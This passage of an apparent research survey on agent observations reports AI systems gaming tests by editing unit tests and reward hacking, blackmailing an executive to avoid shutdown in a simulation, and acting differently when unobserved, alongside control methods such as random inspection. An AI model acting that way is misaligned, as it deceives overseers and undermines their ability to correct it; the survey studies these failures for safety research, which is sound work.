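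The larger model's scores suggest that it learned to use the supervisor's absence. A model whose route did not depend on the supervisor could have a 15-point gap only if it crossed the tile in every episode, which would limit its performance to at most 17. Çağatan and Zhao emphasise a different problem, that the models settle on the shortcut before they discover the safe route. The figures are approximate and come from training that had not fully converged, so a record of the model's routes with and without the supervisor would be better evidence.

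### When an observation creates an incentive

Causal influence diagrams offer a general way to predict which variables an agent will use. Everitt and colleagues applied them to AI agents in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019). A diagram has a node for each decision, each uncertain fact and the agent's reward. Arrows show what influences what, and an arrow into a decision means that the agent observes the fact before it chooses. The Absent Supervisor gridworld needs three arrows:

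- supervisor → route, because the agent sees whether the supervisor is there
- supervisor → reward, because the penalty depends on the supervisor
- route → reward, because the penalty and the number of steps depend on the route

According to *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, a variable has value of information if the agent would benefit from knowing it before deciding, and a response incentive if it influences what an optimal agent decides. The supervisor's presence meets both conditions, and knowing whether the supervisor is there is worth 3 points to the agent.

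The arrows in a causal diagram can sometimes rule out an incentive. If a variable gives no further information about the agent's reward once the decision and the other observations are fixed, an optimal agent can ignore it. A designer can arrange this by removing the arrow from supervisor to reward, for example by imposing the penalty in every episode, whether or not the supervisor is present. The agent could still see the supervisor but would gain nothing by responding. Removing the arrow from supervisor to route instead would hide the supervisor from the agent but leave the loophole in the reward.

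A response incentive can be desirable, as it is for distance to water. A designer can tell desirable incentives from undesirable ones by drawing the diagram twice, once with the agent's reward and once with the outcome the designer wants. Distance to water affects the best action in both diagrams, but the supervisor's presence affects it only in the diagram with the agent's reward. The objection about gaming applies to variables like the supervisor's presence and is not a reason to withhold facts about hazards.

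An agent may also be able to change a variable. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) distinguishes an incentive to respond to a variable from an incentive to control it, and narrows the 2019 definition, which included events that an agent could not feasibly bring about. In the gridworld, a coin toss determines whether the supervisor is present before the agent moves, so the agent cannot control it. *Agent Incentives* (2021) adds that the arrows in a diagram must follow the real causal structure, because two diagrams can imply the same probabilities but differ on whether an agent has an incentive to control something.

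Suppose the gridworld also had a lever that sent the supervisor away, and pulling it added two steps to the shortcut. An agent that could see the supervisor would pull the lever only when the supervisor was present and average 46 points, while an agent that couldn't would pull it every time and score 45, which is still more than the 41 for the safe route. Hiding the supervisor's presence would lower the agent's average score by one point and double how often it tampered with its supervision.

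### Does an agent that knows less defer more?

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that withholding information from an agent does not necessarily make it leave decisions to people, even when the agent and the human have exactly the same goal. In their model, an AI assistant can take an action, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether the action goes ahead. In an earlier version of the game, the human was rational and knew everything relevant, so the assistant could always wait without loss. In this version, each may know something the other does not.

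In the main example, a user asks an assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether its code is the legacy type, which works on version 1.0, or the modern type, which works on 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
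|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user does best to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The best plan therefore has the assistant bypass the user half the time.

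If the assistant can tell the user which type of code it has written, the user can allow the code exactly when it matches the computer. This gives an average of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, and the assistant can always wait for the user's decision. Garber and colleagues prove the general result: if the assistant can convey everything it observes, there is an optimal plan in which it always defers.

Garber and colleagues prove that a partial improvement in communication can reduce deference. In some games, letting the assistant send a larger set of messages makes it defer strictly less often under optimal play, although the payoff never falls. They also find games in which the assistant defers less after it loses information, and others in which it defers less after the human gains some. With new information, the pair can better choose which situations to act in, and this may require the assistant to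 defer more or less often.

These proofs show that such games exist, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often they arise in practice. Their model also assumes a rational human, feedback that doesn't reduce the payoff, and a single round. The assistant bypasses the user for a payoff they share, so the model does not describe gaming. But it undermines the idea that telling an agent less is enough to make it more deferential. In this model, the dependable way to secure deference without lowering the payoff is for the agent to tell its overseer everything it knows.

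### Agents that can see how they are scored

An agent that knows the scoring rule can use it to do the task better or to raise its score without doing the task. Researchers call the second use reward hacking.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports how often OpenAI's o3 model reward hacked on two sets of programming and AI research tasks. It did so in 0.7% of runs on HCAST and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, or in about 30% of runs. On the RE-Bench tasks, the model could read the entire scoring function. METR suggests that this made the function easier to bypass, and that reading it may have prompted the model to think of doing so.

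The comparison cannot isolate the effect of visible scoring. METR notes that the RE-Bench tasks may have been harder and that the software around the model differed. The researchers also searched for reward hacking differently. On RE-Bench, they looked for implausibly high scores, then checked every run in the three groups of tasks where those scores had revealed hacking. On HCAST, they had another model flag suspicious runs for review.

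After o3 produced one of these plans, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. The model answered "no" in all ten trials, so ignorance of the user's wishes does not explain the behaviour. Human experts rarely did anything similar on METR's tasks, even though they had a financial incentive to score well.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) ran a more controlled test of visible scoring in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered the unit tests (short programs that check whether code works) in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, and told models to follow the instructions. A model can then pass only by violating the instructions, so its pass rate measures how often it cheats.

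The researchers varied the models' access to the tests on tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs. By default, the models could read and edit the tests, and GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks in a version where the tests contradicted one another. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Read-only access restored performance on the original tasks and stopped the models from editing the tests. This was particularly effective with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing them. Models could still cheat by writing code that satisfied the faulty tests.

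Hiding the tests removes the opportunity to cheat, since a model that cannot see a false test has almost no way of passing it, but the near-zero result does not show that the models became more willing to follow instructions. The loss of honest performance is equally important, and it occurred because the models needed the tests to learn what their code had to do. Feedback on failed attempts also helped with both legitimate work and cheating. Averaged over the models, allowing several submissions raised the pass rate on solvable tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

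Some changes reduced cheating while leaving the tests visible. With a strict prompt to stop and explain if a test was wrong, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time on a simpler set of problems, compared with 92% under looser wording. On the SWE-bench tasks, where the models already had strict instructions, letting them end a task by flagging it for a human gave them an honest way to finish when they could not otherwise complete it. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

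More recent models still cheat on these tasks. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) used the version with contradictory tests and kept the strict prompt. Four Claude Sonnet and Opus models cheated on 28% to 30% of the tasks, and Claude Fable 5 cheated on 18%. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% in the 2025 study, but the two set-ups differ, so the comparison is only rough.

Liang and colleagues then gave the models notes that the models had written for themselves during ten earlier sessions, in which the tests really were out of date and updating them was correct. With the notes, Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%, while Fable 5's went from 18% to 19%. The models had the same access to the tests with and without the notes, so visibility cannot explain the increase. Opus 4.8 had carried a legitimate habit into a situation where it was wrong, much as the driving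 policies learned habits from speed readings that worked badly in other situations.

Hiding the scoring rule can also cause problems. If knowing the rule would help an agent score higher, the rule has value of information even when the designer hides it, and an agent with some way of discovering it has a reason to try. METR describes a related case from one of its programming tasks, in which the agent often wrongly assumed that the answers were available to it and tried to write code to read them.

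### Telling a model that it is in a test

A test is a form of supervision, and evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its belief that it is. If a model behaves well only when it believes it is being tested, its test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

The best-known figures come from *Agentic Misalignment* by Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). In one of their simulations, an AI agent with access to a fictional company's e-mail learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it said the situation was a test.

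This is a correlation, because the researchers sorted the runs afterwards by what the model had written rather than assigning the belief. In runs where the model was already reasoning cautiously, it might also have been more likely to remark that this was a test. The stated belief would then accompany good behaviour without causing it. To establish a cause, researchers have to change the signal or the belief themselves and observe whether behaviour changes.

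Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to follow a conditional policy. The model complied perfectly when the prompt explicitly indicated an evaluation, but its behaviour diverged when the prompt only implied one. An explicit test label can therefore control a model's behaviour. But Santos-Grueiro trained the model to act this way, so the experiment shows that such a policy is possible, not that ordinary training produces it.

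The paper also gives a theoretical reason to worry about such policies. It writes a policy as π(a | h, z), where a is the action, h the history of the interaction and z any signal that correlates with being in a test. Let P_θ(D) be the probability that a test of model θ produces the data D. If two models θ and θ′ satisfy

P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every possible D

then no analysis of the test data can tell them apart, however differently they behave elsewhere. Suppose an inspector in the gridworld watches only episodes with the supervisor present. An agent that always takes the safe route and an agent that takes it only under supervision produce identical records. More inspections of the same kind would not help. The inspector would need to observe the agent when it believes nobody is watching, or examine its internal workings.

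Telling a model that it is not being tested does not always convince it. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, gave several models a system prompt stating that they were deployed, then asked whether the interaction was an evaluation. The models still answered "evaluation" between 15% and 55% of the time, and those answers were correct, because every conversation was part of an experiment. Text written in the style of an AI researcher, with technical vocabulary and citations, raised the rate by 13 to 27 percentage points compared with text in an ordinary style.

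Baek and colleagues chose the prompt and the writing style, so these results are causal evidence about what affects a model's answer, but they do not show that the answer affects how safely the model acts. The researchers also dispute the usual assumption that models behave better when they detect a test. A model that hides bad intentions should do so, but a sycophantic model, one that tries to give people what they seem to want, might behave worse if it infers that the researchers want to see something alarming. In support, they report that training models to be more sycophantic made them more sensitive to signs of evaluation. They also examined the models' internal activity and concluded that current methods cannot tell the two explanations apart.

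*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared what models represent internally with what they write. In six open models, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity could separate test prompts from ordinary ones, with best scores above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ordinary prompts came from chat logs and the test prompts from an honesty benchmark, so the classifier may have responded partly to the kind of question. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no mention of being in a test. Across prompts, the correlation between the internal signal and such mentions never exceeded 0.19.

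The researchers then added the internal signal for "evaluation" to four of the models as the models wrote. This raised their average score for remarks about testing by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The signal can therefore cause a model to talk about being in a test, even though its natural variation barely predicts when the model will do so. Heidari and colleagues measured only what the models wrote about testing, not whether the signal makes them behave more safely. Their results suggest that counting a model's remarks is a poor way to measure its evaluation awareness, because a model can represent whether it is being tested without mentioning it.

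### How well hiding works when agents can guess

One reply to critics who would withhold these variables is that a capable agent will infer them. Leike and colleagues anticipated this in 2017. They gave their agent the supervisor's presence both as a separate input and within its picture of the grid, to represent the clues that a real setting would unavoidably contain. Similarly, imitation-learning policies could recover their previous action from two consecutive observations, even when they weren't given it.

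How much this matters depends on how accurate the guess is. Suppose the agent in the gridworld cannot see the supervisor but has a clue that is correct with probability q. Since the supervisor is present half of the time, there is a probability of 1 − q that the supervisor is present when the clue indicates otherwise. The shortcut has the higher expected reward only if this probability is below 1/5, so the clue must be more than 80% accurate. If the penalty were 60 instead of 30, the clue would have to be more than 90% accurate. Hiding a variable can therefore work even if the agent can partly infer it, especially when the penalty is large.

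In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of transcripts, one from real use of a coding assistant and one from a simulation of similar tasks, and asked which was the evaluation. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. A clue that unreliable would not make the shortcut worthwhile in the gridworld.

The risk, however, lies in tasks with higher stakes than ordinary coding. The same researchers built scenarios in which a model could sabotage AI safety research, and every model they tested judged these more test-like than real use. Better simulation can solve only part of this problem, because a model rarely meets such high-stakes situations in deployment and the task itself is therefore a clue. Without any prompting, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases,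 or 17.1% when it could reason first. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage, but they acknowledge that a model might attempt it only when confident of not being caught.

The danger comes from an agent's ability to recognise when nobody is checking, not from suspicion alone. A model that always believed it was being tested would have no occasion to behave differently, just as an agent in the gridworld that always expected a supervisor would always take the safe route. The study by Baek and colleagues contained no real deployment for the models to recognise, so the rates at which they answered "evaluation" do not measure this danger. The paired comparisons by Souly and colleagues come closer to measuring it.

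Leike and colleagues suggested using such suspicion by inspecting at random, so that an agent always has reason to behave as if someone were watching. In their gridworld, unpredictable inspections in slightly more than one episode in five would be enough. For this to work, the agent must be unable to detect the inspections, the penalty must outweigh the gain, and there must be no easy way to evade inspection, such as the lever that sends the supervisor away.

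An alternative is to let the agent see its supervisor but remove any benefit from responding to the supervisor's presence. *Parenting* (2019) trained an agent through human feedback in a version of the gridworld where the supervisor was always present. The supervisor's departure carried no reward or penalty, and the agent never got away with taking the shortcut. When the researchers removed the supervisor, the agent's policy remained optimal in 96 of 100 trials. In the other four, the agent ran into a wall because a grid without a supervisor was unfamiliar, which is an ordinary failure under distribution shift. This method avoids teaching the agent to exploit the supervisor's absence, but it depends on the agent treating a grid without a supervisor like one with a supervisor.

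Leike and colleagues also proposed a training penalty proportional to the mutual information between the agent's actions and the supervision variable. An agent that ignores the supervisor incurs no penalty, and the penalty grows as the agent's route depends more closely on the supervisor's presence. The designer must record the variable during training to apply the penalty, but the agent need not receive it as an input. Unlike hiding the explicit variable, the penalty can also discourage the agent from using other clues that reveal the supervisor's presence, provided that training includes those clues.

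Penalties for observed misbehaviour are less dependable. METR warns that punishing a model whenever a monitor detects reward hacking also rewards the model for hacking in ways the monitor doesn't detect. METR instead suggests using the monitor to find loopholes, then fixing the scoring function so that the model no longer gains by exploiting them.

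## Whether being told beats inferring when conditions change

An agent has little opportunity to game variables such as friction, gravity and the weight of a load. For these variables, the question is whether a policy copes better with new conditions when it is given the value or when it has to infer it. Researchers have tested this by training simulated robots at some values and running them, without further training, at others.

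### Hidden, supplied and inferred context

The usual model for such tests is the contextual Markov decision process, a family of environments that share their states and actions but differ in a context c. In context c, action a in state s leads to the next state s′ with probability P_c(s′ | s, a). The context stays fixed during an episode but may change between episodes. It can also affect the reward, though in most of the experiments below it changes only the effects of actions.

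The experiments compare three designs:

- hidden context: π(a | s)
- supplied context: π(a | s, c)
- inferred context: π(a | s, z), where z = g(the last K steps)

In the inferred design, a context encoder, the network g, turns recent states, actions and results into a short list of numbers z. If a robot pushes off and slides further than usual, z can come to represent ice. Designers often train the encoder by using z to predict the next state. All three designs normally train on the same spread of contexts, so a policy with hidden context trains on many floors but has no input identifying the current one.

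*Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) proves that hiding the context must hurt performance unless one policy is optimal in every context. If there is no such policy, there is a conflict state, where the best action depends on the context. A policy that sees only the state has to act the same way there in every context, so it is wrong in at least one.

A test value can lie between the training values (interpolation) or beyond them (extrapolation). Results differ so much between the two cases that an average over both can be misleading.

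### A correct number and a wrong action

Suppose a robot moves towards the water at 2 metres per second and must decide when to brake. It needs v²/(2μg) = 0.2/μ metres to stop, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is rounded to 10 m/s². It trains on two floors, with friction 0.8 and 0.4, and always receives the correct value of μ. The table shows how far from the water three possible policies start to brake. One has learned a straight line through the two training cases, another uses the braking distance for the nearest training value of μ, and the last ignores friction.

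| Friction | Distance needed (m) | Straight line | Nearest value | Ignores friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (trained) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 (trained) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (between) | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 (beyond) | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

None of the three policies enters the water in training. At a friction of 0.7, only the nearest-value policy does. At 0.2, all three do, although the robot receives the exact friction value. That value helps only if the network has learned how braking distance varies with friction, and it cannot learn from two floors that the distance is proportional to 1/μ.

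One remedy is to supply a variable closer to the decision. If the designer computes the braking distance and gives it to the policy, the rule "brake when the distance to the water is down to the braking distance" is the same on every floor. This resembles measuring the robot arm's height from the table instead of from a fixed point, and it works as long as the designer's formula holds.

The other remedy is to train on more contexts. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, studied policies that receive the context but train at a single value c₀. They compared ordinary training with training on real data from nearby contexts, and with a method that creates such data artificially. If f_c(s, a) is the state that follows action a in context c, the artificial version is

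f_c(s, a) ≈ f_c₀(s, a) + (c − c₀) · ∂f/∂c

with the derivative taken at c₀. On a pendulum task with varying gravity and a varying target, both kinds of extra data consistently beat ordinary training, even though all the policies received the context. In another task, the context set the speed at which a simulated cheetah should run. The extra data helped for most target speeds, but ordinary training did best above 2.6. The method needs the derivatives of the environment's equations, and the error in its estimates of future reward can grow with the square of the distance from c₀, so it is a tool for nearby contexts.

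### Mixed results from the first systematic test

Benjamins and colleagues built CARL, a library of 20 environments in which researchers can set properties such as gravity, friction and mass. Their standard experiment used 128 sampled combinations of these properties, called contexts, and 10 training runs, though several tests used other numbers. They first tested whether hiding the context hurt performance. On CartPole, where a moving cart must keep a pole upright, they trained one general policy on 64 pole lengths without telling it the length, and a separate specialist for each length. The general policy completed around 40% fewer episodes than the specialists.

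They then supplied the context in the simplest way, by appending its value to the observation.

| Task | What varied | Effect of supplying it |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | viscosity | faster and steadier learning, higher final score, fewer failures in testing |
| Pendulum | length | no meaningful difference in the mean; better at some new lengths, far worse at others |
| CartPole | pole length and time between actions | better when the time between actions was long |
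| CartPole | pole length and gravity | much worse than hiding it |

Neither design extrapolated reliably on CartPole. Benjamins and colleagues suspect that the effects of pole length and gravity cancel out, so the policy did not need their values, which would explain why supplying them did not help. The harm may have come from the network having two more inputs to fit, as in the driving experiments where extra inputs became shortcuts.

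A supplied context can also be redundant because the state already reveals it. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, illustrate this with a gridworld where a hidden wind pushes the agent. After a few steps the agent has drifted downwind, so its position is evidence of the wind's direction. They measure what the context adds with

I(c; s′ | s, a)

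which is the average reduction in prediction error (in log loss) from revealing c to an ideal predictor that already has the state and action. When they compared winds at every interior position, treating all winds as equally likely, the value was 0.871. At the positions the agent actually visited, weighted by the winds that had taken it there, the value was only 0.077. Moving the agent to a random position every two steps, which erased most of the evidence, raised it to 0.723.

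If a policy performs equally well with context hidden or supplied, it may therefore already have had the information. Smirnov and colleagues measured prediction under random actions and trained no policies, so their results do not show how often this explains ties in the control experiments. A small gain in predicting the next state could also matter a great deal for safety if it comes at the step before the agent enters the water.

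### Beating the supposed upper bound

In *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024) treated the performance of a policy given the exact context as an upper bound, but their own method, which infers the context, sometimes exceeded it. They trained the context encoder together with the policy so that the encoder's output, z, would capture whatever helped the policy act. The table gives the area under the reward curve during training, averaged over 10 runs.

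| Task | What varied | Hidden | Supplied | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | time between actions | 287,170 | 283,847 | 285,528 |
| Pendulum | length | −115,649 | −80,745 | −78,892 |
| MountainCar | engine power | 1,722 | 1,104,599 | 510,677 |
| Ant | torso mass | 57,552 | −20,673 | 62,282 |

Policies that inferred the context scored higher than policies that were given it on three of the four tasks, but the margins were about 1% on CartPole and 2% on Pendulum. Inference was clearly better only on Ant, a four-legged robot, where supplying the torso mass was worse than hiding it. When Ndir and colleagues tested new masses, supplying the mass was also substantially worse than inferring the context. On MountainCar, where a car has to climb a steep slope, policies that were given the context scored more than twice as high as policies that inferred it. Some of the engine power values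 there were negative, which reverses the engine, so a policy that mistakes the context drives the wrong way.

These results do not contradict the value-of-information argument, which concerns only the best possible policy. The comparison during training also slightly favours inference, because the encoder could use earlier episodes from the same context. In testing, it had only the current episode and began with no evidence.

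A method can outperform policies that are given the context and still not be robust. Ndir and colleagues scaled their test scores so that 0 matches random actions and 1 matches an agent trained only at the task's default context value. On Pendulum, their method scored 1.01 for pendulum lengths within the training range and −0.03 for lengths outside it.

### Beyond the training range

Two later studies used Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined episodes. Dreamer has a memory, so even its hidden-context version can gather evidence about the context during an episode. In *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024) compared that version with two that were given the context. One had it appended to the observation, and the other had it fed to the main parts of the model and to the policy. They sampled 100 training contexts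 and trained each version 10 times. They scored extrapolation on a scale where 0 matches a random policy and 1 matches an expert.

| Task, input and what varied | Hidden | Appended | Fed throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, images, pole length | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Walker, sensor readings, motor strength | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Walker, sensor readings, motor strength and gravity | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
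| Walker, images, motor strength and gravity | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Every interpolation score in these four settings was above 0.92, so testing only within the training range would have hidden most of the differences. Feeding the context throughout the model gave the best results overall and more than doubled the score for unfamiliar pole lengths, though only to 0.37. When both properties of Walker varied and the input came from sensors, the hidden-context version extrapolated best.

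Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, added an encoder to Dreamer that infers context, and compared this with supplying the context directly. In Ball-in-Cup, where a robot has to swing a ball on a string into a cup, they trained with gravity between 4.9 and 14.7 and tested as low as 0.98 and as high as 19.6, with similar changes to the string. With sensor readings, inferred context scored 0.372 in extrapolation, compared with 0.227 and 0.278 for two ways of supplying the true values. Inferred context also scored higher on Ball-in-Cup with images and on Walker with sensor readings, but supplied context scored slightly higher on Walker with images, at 0.777 to 0.758.

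Röder and colleagues suggest that policies overfit to the true values. The braking example makes this plausible, because the network has never received a gravity reading of 19.6 but may have seen movements that partly resemble the ball's. The researchers did not test this explanation separately, and their encoder adds a network and a training objective that the supplied versions lack. They also used the variant of their method that suited each task. The safest reading is that exact values do not ensure extrapolation, and that inference sometimes does somewhat better but still scores poorly.

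### When contexts require opposite actions

A policy needs the context more when the best actions in different contexts conflict more. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (Beukman, Jarvis et al., 2023) describes an agent whose context determines which circle on a plane it must reach. If the circles overlap, the agent can head for the overlap without knowing which one is the goal. If they lie in different directions, it has to visit them in turn, and its reward can be arbitrarily worse than that of an agent that knows the context.

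Beukman and colleagues also changed how the context enters the network. In their Decision Adapter, a second network converts the context into some of the policy's weights, so the context can change how the policy responds to the state. They found that when some supplied variables were irrelevant, this was more robust than appending the context. That matters for safety because a designer may not know in advance which variables will be relevant.

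*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) compares the three designs most directly. Some of its tasks vary only properties such as gravity, so one policy can do well in every context. In most of the others, the context reverses or swaps the controls. The study used 20 training contexts and 10 training runs. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine trained, interpolated and extrapolated contexts.

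| Design | One policy can suit all contexts | Contexts need different policies |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden, no memory | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Hidden, with memory | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Supplied, appended | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Supplied, generates weights | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Inferred, appended | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Inferred, generates weights | 0.76 | 0.80 |

In the left column, appending the true context did not improve the score over hiding it. In the right column, it raised the score from 0.41 to 0.74, but a basic encoder or a memory raised it almost as much. Having the information in some form therefore mattered more than whether the designer supplied it or the agent inferred it, and more than how it entered the network. The best inferred design beat the best supplied design by 0.03, but its encoder also had other improvements, so this lead does not show that inference itself is better.

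### Teachers that see the true state

Another way to train a policy to infer a variable is to give the variable to a teacher and train a student to imitate the teacher without it. In *Learning by Cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) first trained a driving agent that received a map of the road showing the true positions of cars, pedestrians and traffic lights. They then trained a second agent to make the same decisions from a camera image. Because the teacher was a network in a simulator, it could show the right decision in any situation the student got into, which recordings of a human driver cannot do. The student was the first agent to complete every task in the original CARLA driving benchmark, and it committed about a tenth as many infractions as the previous best method.

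Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) applied a similar idea to a four-legged robot in *RMA*, short for Rapid Motor Adaptation. In simulation, an encoder compressed the true friction, load, motor strength and other properties into eight numbers, and the policy learned to walk using these numbers as input. A second network then learned to estimate them from the last half-second of movement. On the physical robot, the policy had only these estimates. In simulated tests beyond the training ranges, the robot succeeded in about 74% of trials with the estimated numbers and 76% with the true ones, compared with 62% for a policy trained with neither. When the second network estimated the physical properties themselves instead of the eight numbers, the robot succeeded in about 57%.

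When a property quickly affects how a robot moves, giving the policy access to it during training can provide most of the benefit of giving it access at deployment. The more recent encoders from Röder, Benad and their colleagues learn by predicting the next state, so they don't need a teacher.

A student cannot copy a decision that depends on something it has no evidence about. Suppose a cart's controls are reversed in half of all episodes. A teacher that knows whether they are reversed applies a force of +1 or −1 to move the cart to the right. A student that minimises its squared error learns the average of the two, which is 0. If the cart starts at rest and the student does not push, it gets no evidence of whether the controls are reversed, so the cart may never move. An agent trained on reward can learn to give a small push and watch the result, which is sensible in the middle of a room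 but dangerous at the edge of the water.

The case for access at deployment is strongest when a policy meets a hazard before it has the evidence to infer it. A policy that is given the friction can use it from the first step, whereas one that infers it has to move first. Some variables, such as water around a corner, can't be inferred from recent movement at all.

### Few tests count violations

The CARL, Ndir, Dreamer and Benad comparisons measured reward, not safety violations. Reward can rise even as accidents become more common, as it did for the island agent with the imperfect sensor.

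Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, are an exception. Their agent predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions learned in advance,

ŝ′ = Σ_i b_i · g_i(s, a)

and keeps refitting the weights b_i to its recent experience. The weights serve as its inferred context. The policy receives them as extra inputs, and a shield uses them to predict where each action would lead. The shield rejects actions predicted to come too close to a hazard, with a safety margin based on recent prediction errors. In simulated tasks with unfamiliar dynamics, this agent achieved a better balance of reward and safety than the baselines, some of which received the true parameters. But it also had the shield and a training objective that discouraged costly actions, so its advantage does not show that inferring is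 safer than being told.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a shield that learns the environment's dynamics with one that has the true dynamics. In most environments, the two led to about the same number of violations during training, although the shield with the true dynamics generally left the agent freer to explore. Here, too, being told had little advantage over learning, but the knowledge was in the shield, not the policy.

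Neither study compares violations beyond the training range for the same policy with the context hidden, supplied and inferred. Mani and colleagues transferred a steps-to-cost model to a new task, but their policy kept training there, so the experiment does not test a finished policy. The claim that supplying a safety variable makes a finished policy safer in new conditions therefore rests mostly on experiments about reward.

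## Whether the benefit survives wrong or tampered values

In the experiments on friction and gravity, the researchers always supplied the correct value. Outside a simulator, the value has to come from a source such as a sensor, another neural network or the software that passes text to a language model. Even a policy that responds perfectly to every reading can cause an accident if a reading is wrong.

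### A distance reading that is off by one cell

Suppose the island's coastline varies, and the policy receives the robot's coordinates and its distance to water but no picture. It has learned to head straight for the goal when the distance is two or more, where no single move can reach the water, and to turn back when the distance is one. If the sensor reads one cell too high, a robot one cell from the water receives a distance of two, so it heads for the goal and enters the water if the next cell on its path is water. If the sensor reads one cell too low, the robot stays dry but turns back too early and may never reach a goal near the shore.

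The designer could subtract one from every reading. This protects against errors of one cell, but makes the robot too cautious whenever the reading is right.

A policy that also receives the picture can estimate the distance itself and act on the smaller of the reading and its estimate, so it is in danger only when both are too high. If the reading is too high on 1% of steps, the estimate is too high on 5%, and the errors are independent, both are too high on one step in 2,000. Both may be too high more often than that, because a network that computes the reading from the same picture will tend to fail on the same difficult pictures, and an attacker who controls the camera can falsify both.

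Training must also reward the policy for comparing the reading with the picture. If the reading was always right in training, checking it earned no reward, and the policy may have learned to ignore the picture. A policy behind a strict bottleneck never receives the picture, so it cannot detect a conflict and depends on a person to correct the reading.

### Why a safe policy is easy to push over its limit

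Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, studied policies whose observations an adversary can falsify. The adversary can change each number in the observation by at most ε, without changing the true state. Because the adversary can change any part of the observation, the experiments do not isolate the effect of falsifying a supplied safety variable, but they show what can happen when an adversary alters the readings a policy acts on.

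In their Run tasks, a simulated robot earns reward for running fast but incurs cost if it breaks a speed limit or crosses a boundary. In their Circle tasks, it earns reward for following a large circle but has to stay within a narrower safe region. In both, some unsafe policies earn more than any safe one. Liu and colleagues prove that the best safe policy π* then uses its whole safety budget β on average:

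J_C(π*) = β

Suppose, for example, that the budget is 3, and one policy has a cost of 2 and a reward of 40, while an unsafe policy has a cost of 6 and a reward of 50. An agent that follows the unsafe policy in a quarter of its episodes and the first policy in the rest has an average cost of 3 and an average reward of 42.5. The first policy isn't the best available because it leaves some of the budget unused. (The proof assumes that the agent can mix policies in this way.) Because the best policy has no budget to spare, any cost added by false readings puts it over the limit.

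A policy that acts on false observations behaves like some other policy acting on true ones. If the false observations raise its reward above what any safe policy can earn, that other policy must be unsafe. An operator who monitored only the reward would see this unsafe behavior as an improvement.

Liu and colleagues tested this with perturbations chosen to raise the reward. They also tried adversarial training, in which the policy learns while an adversary falsifies its observations. The adversarially trained policies below learned against perturbations chosen to raise the cost. The figures are averages over five training runs.

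| Task | Reward, standard policy: true → false readings | Cost, standard policy: true → false readings | Reward after adversarial training, true readings | Cost after adversarial training, false readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 → 625 | 0.2 → 184.1 | 506 | 0.02 |
| Drone-Run | 346 → 359 | 0 → 78.8 | 263 | 13.5 |
| Ant-Run | 703 → 714 | 1.3 → 120.7 | 615 | 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | 447 → 296 | 1.3 → 89.2 | 270 | 9.0 |
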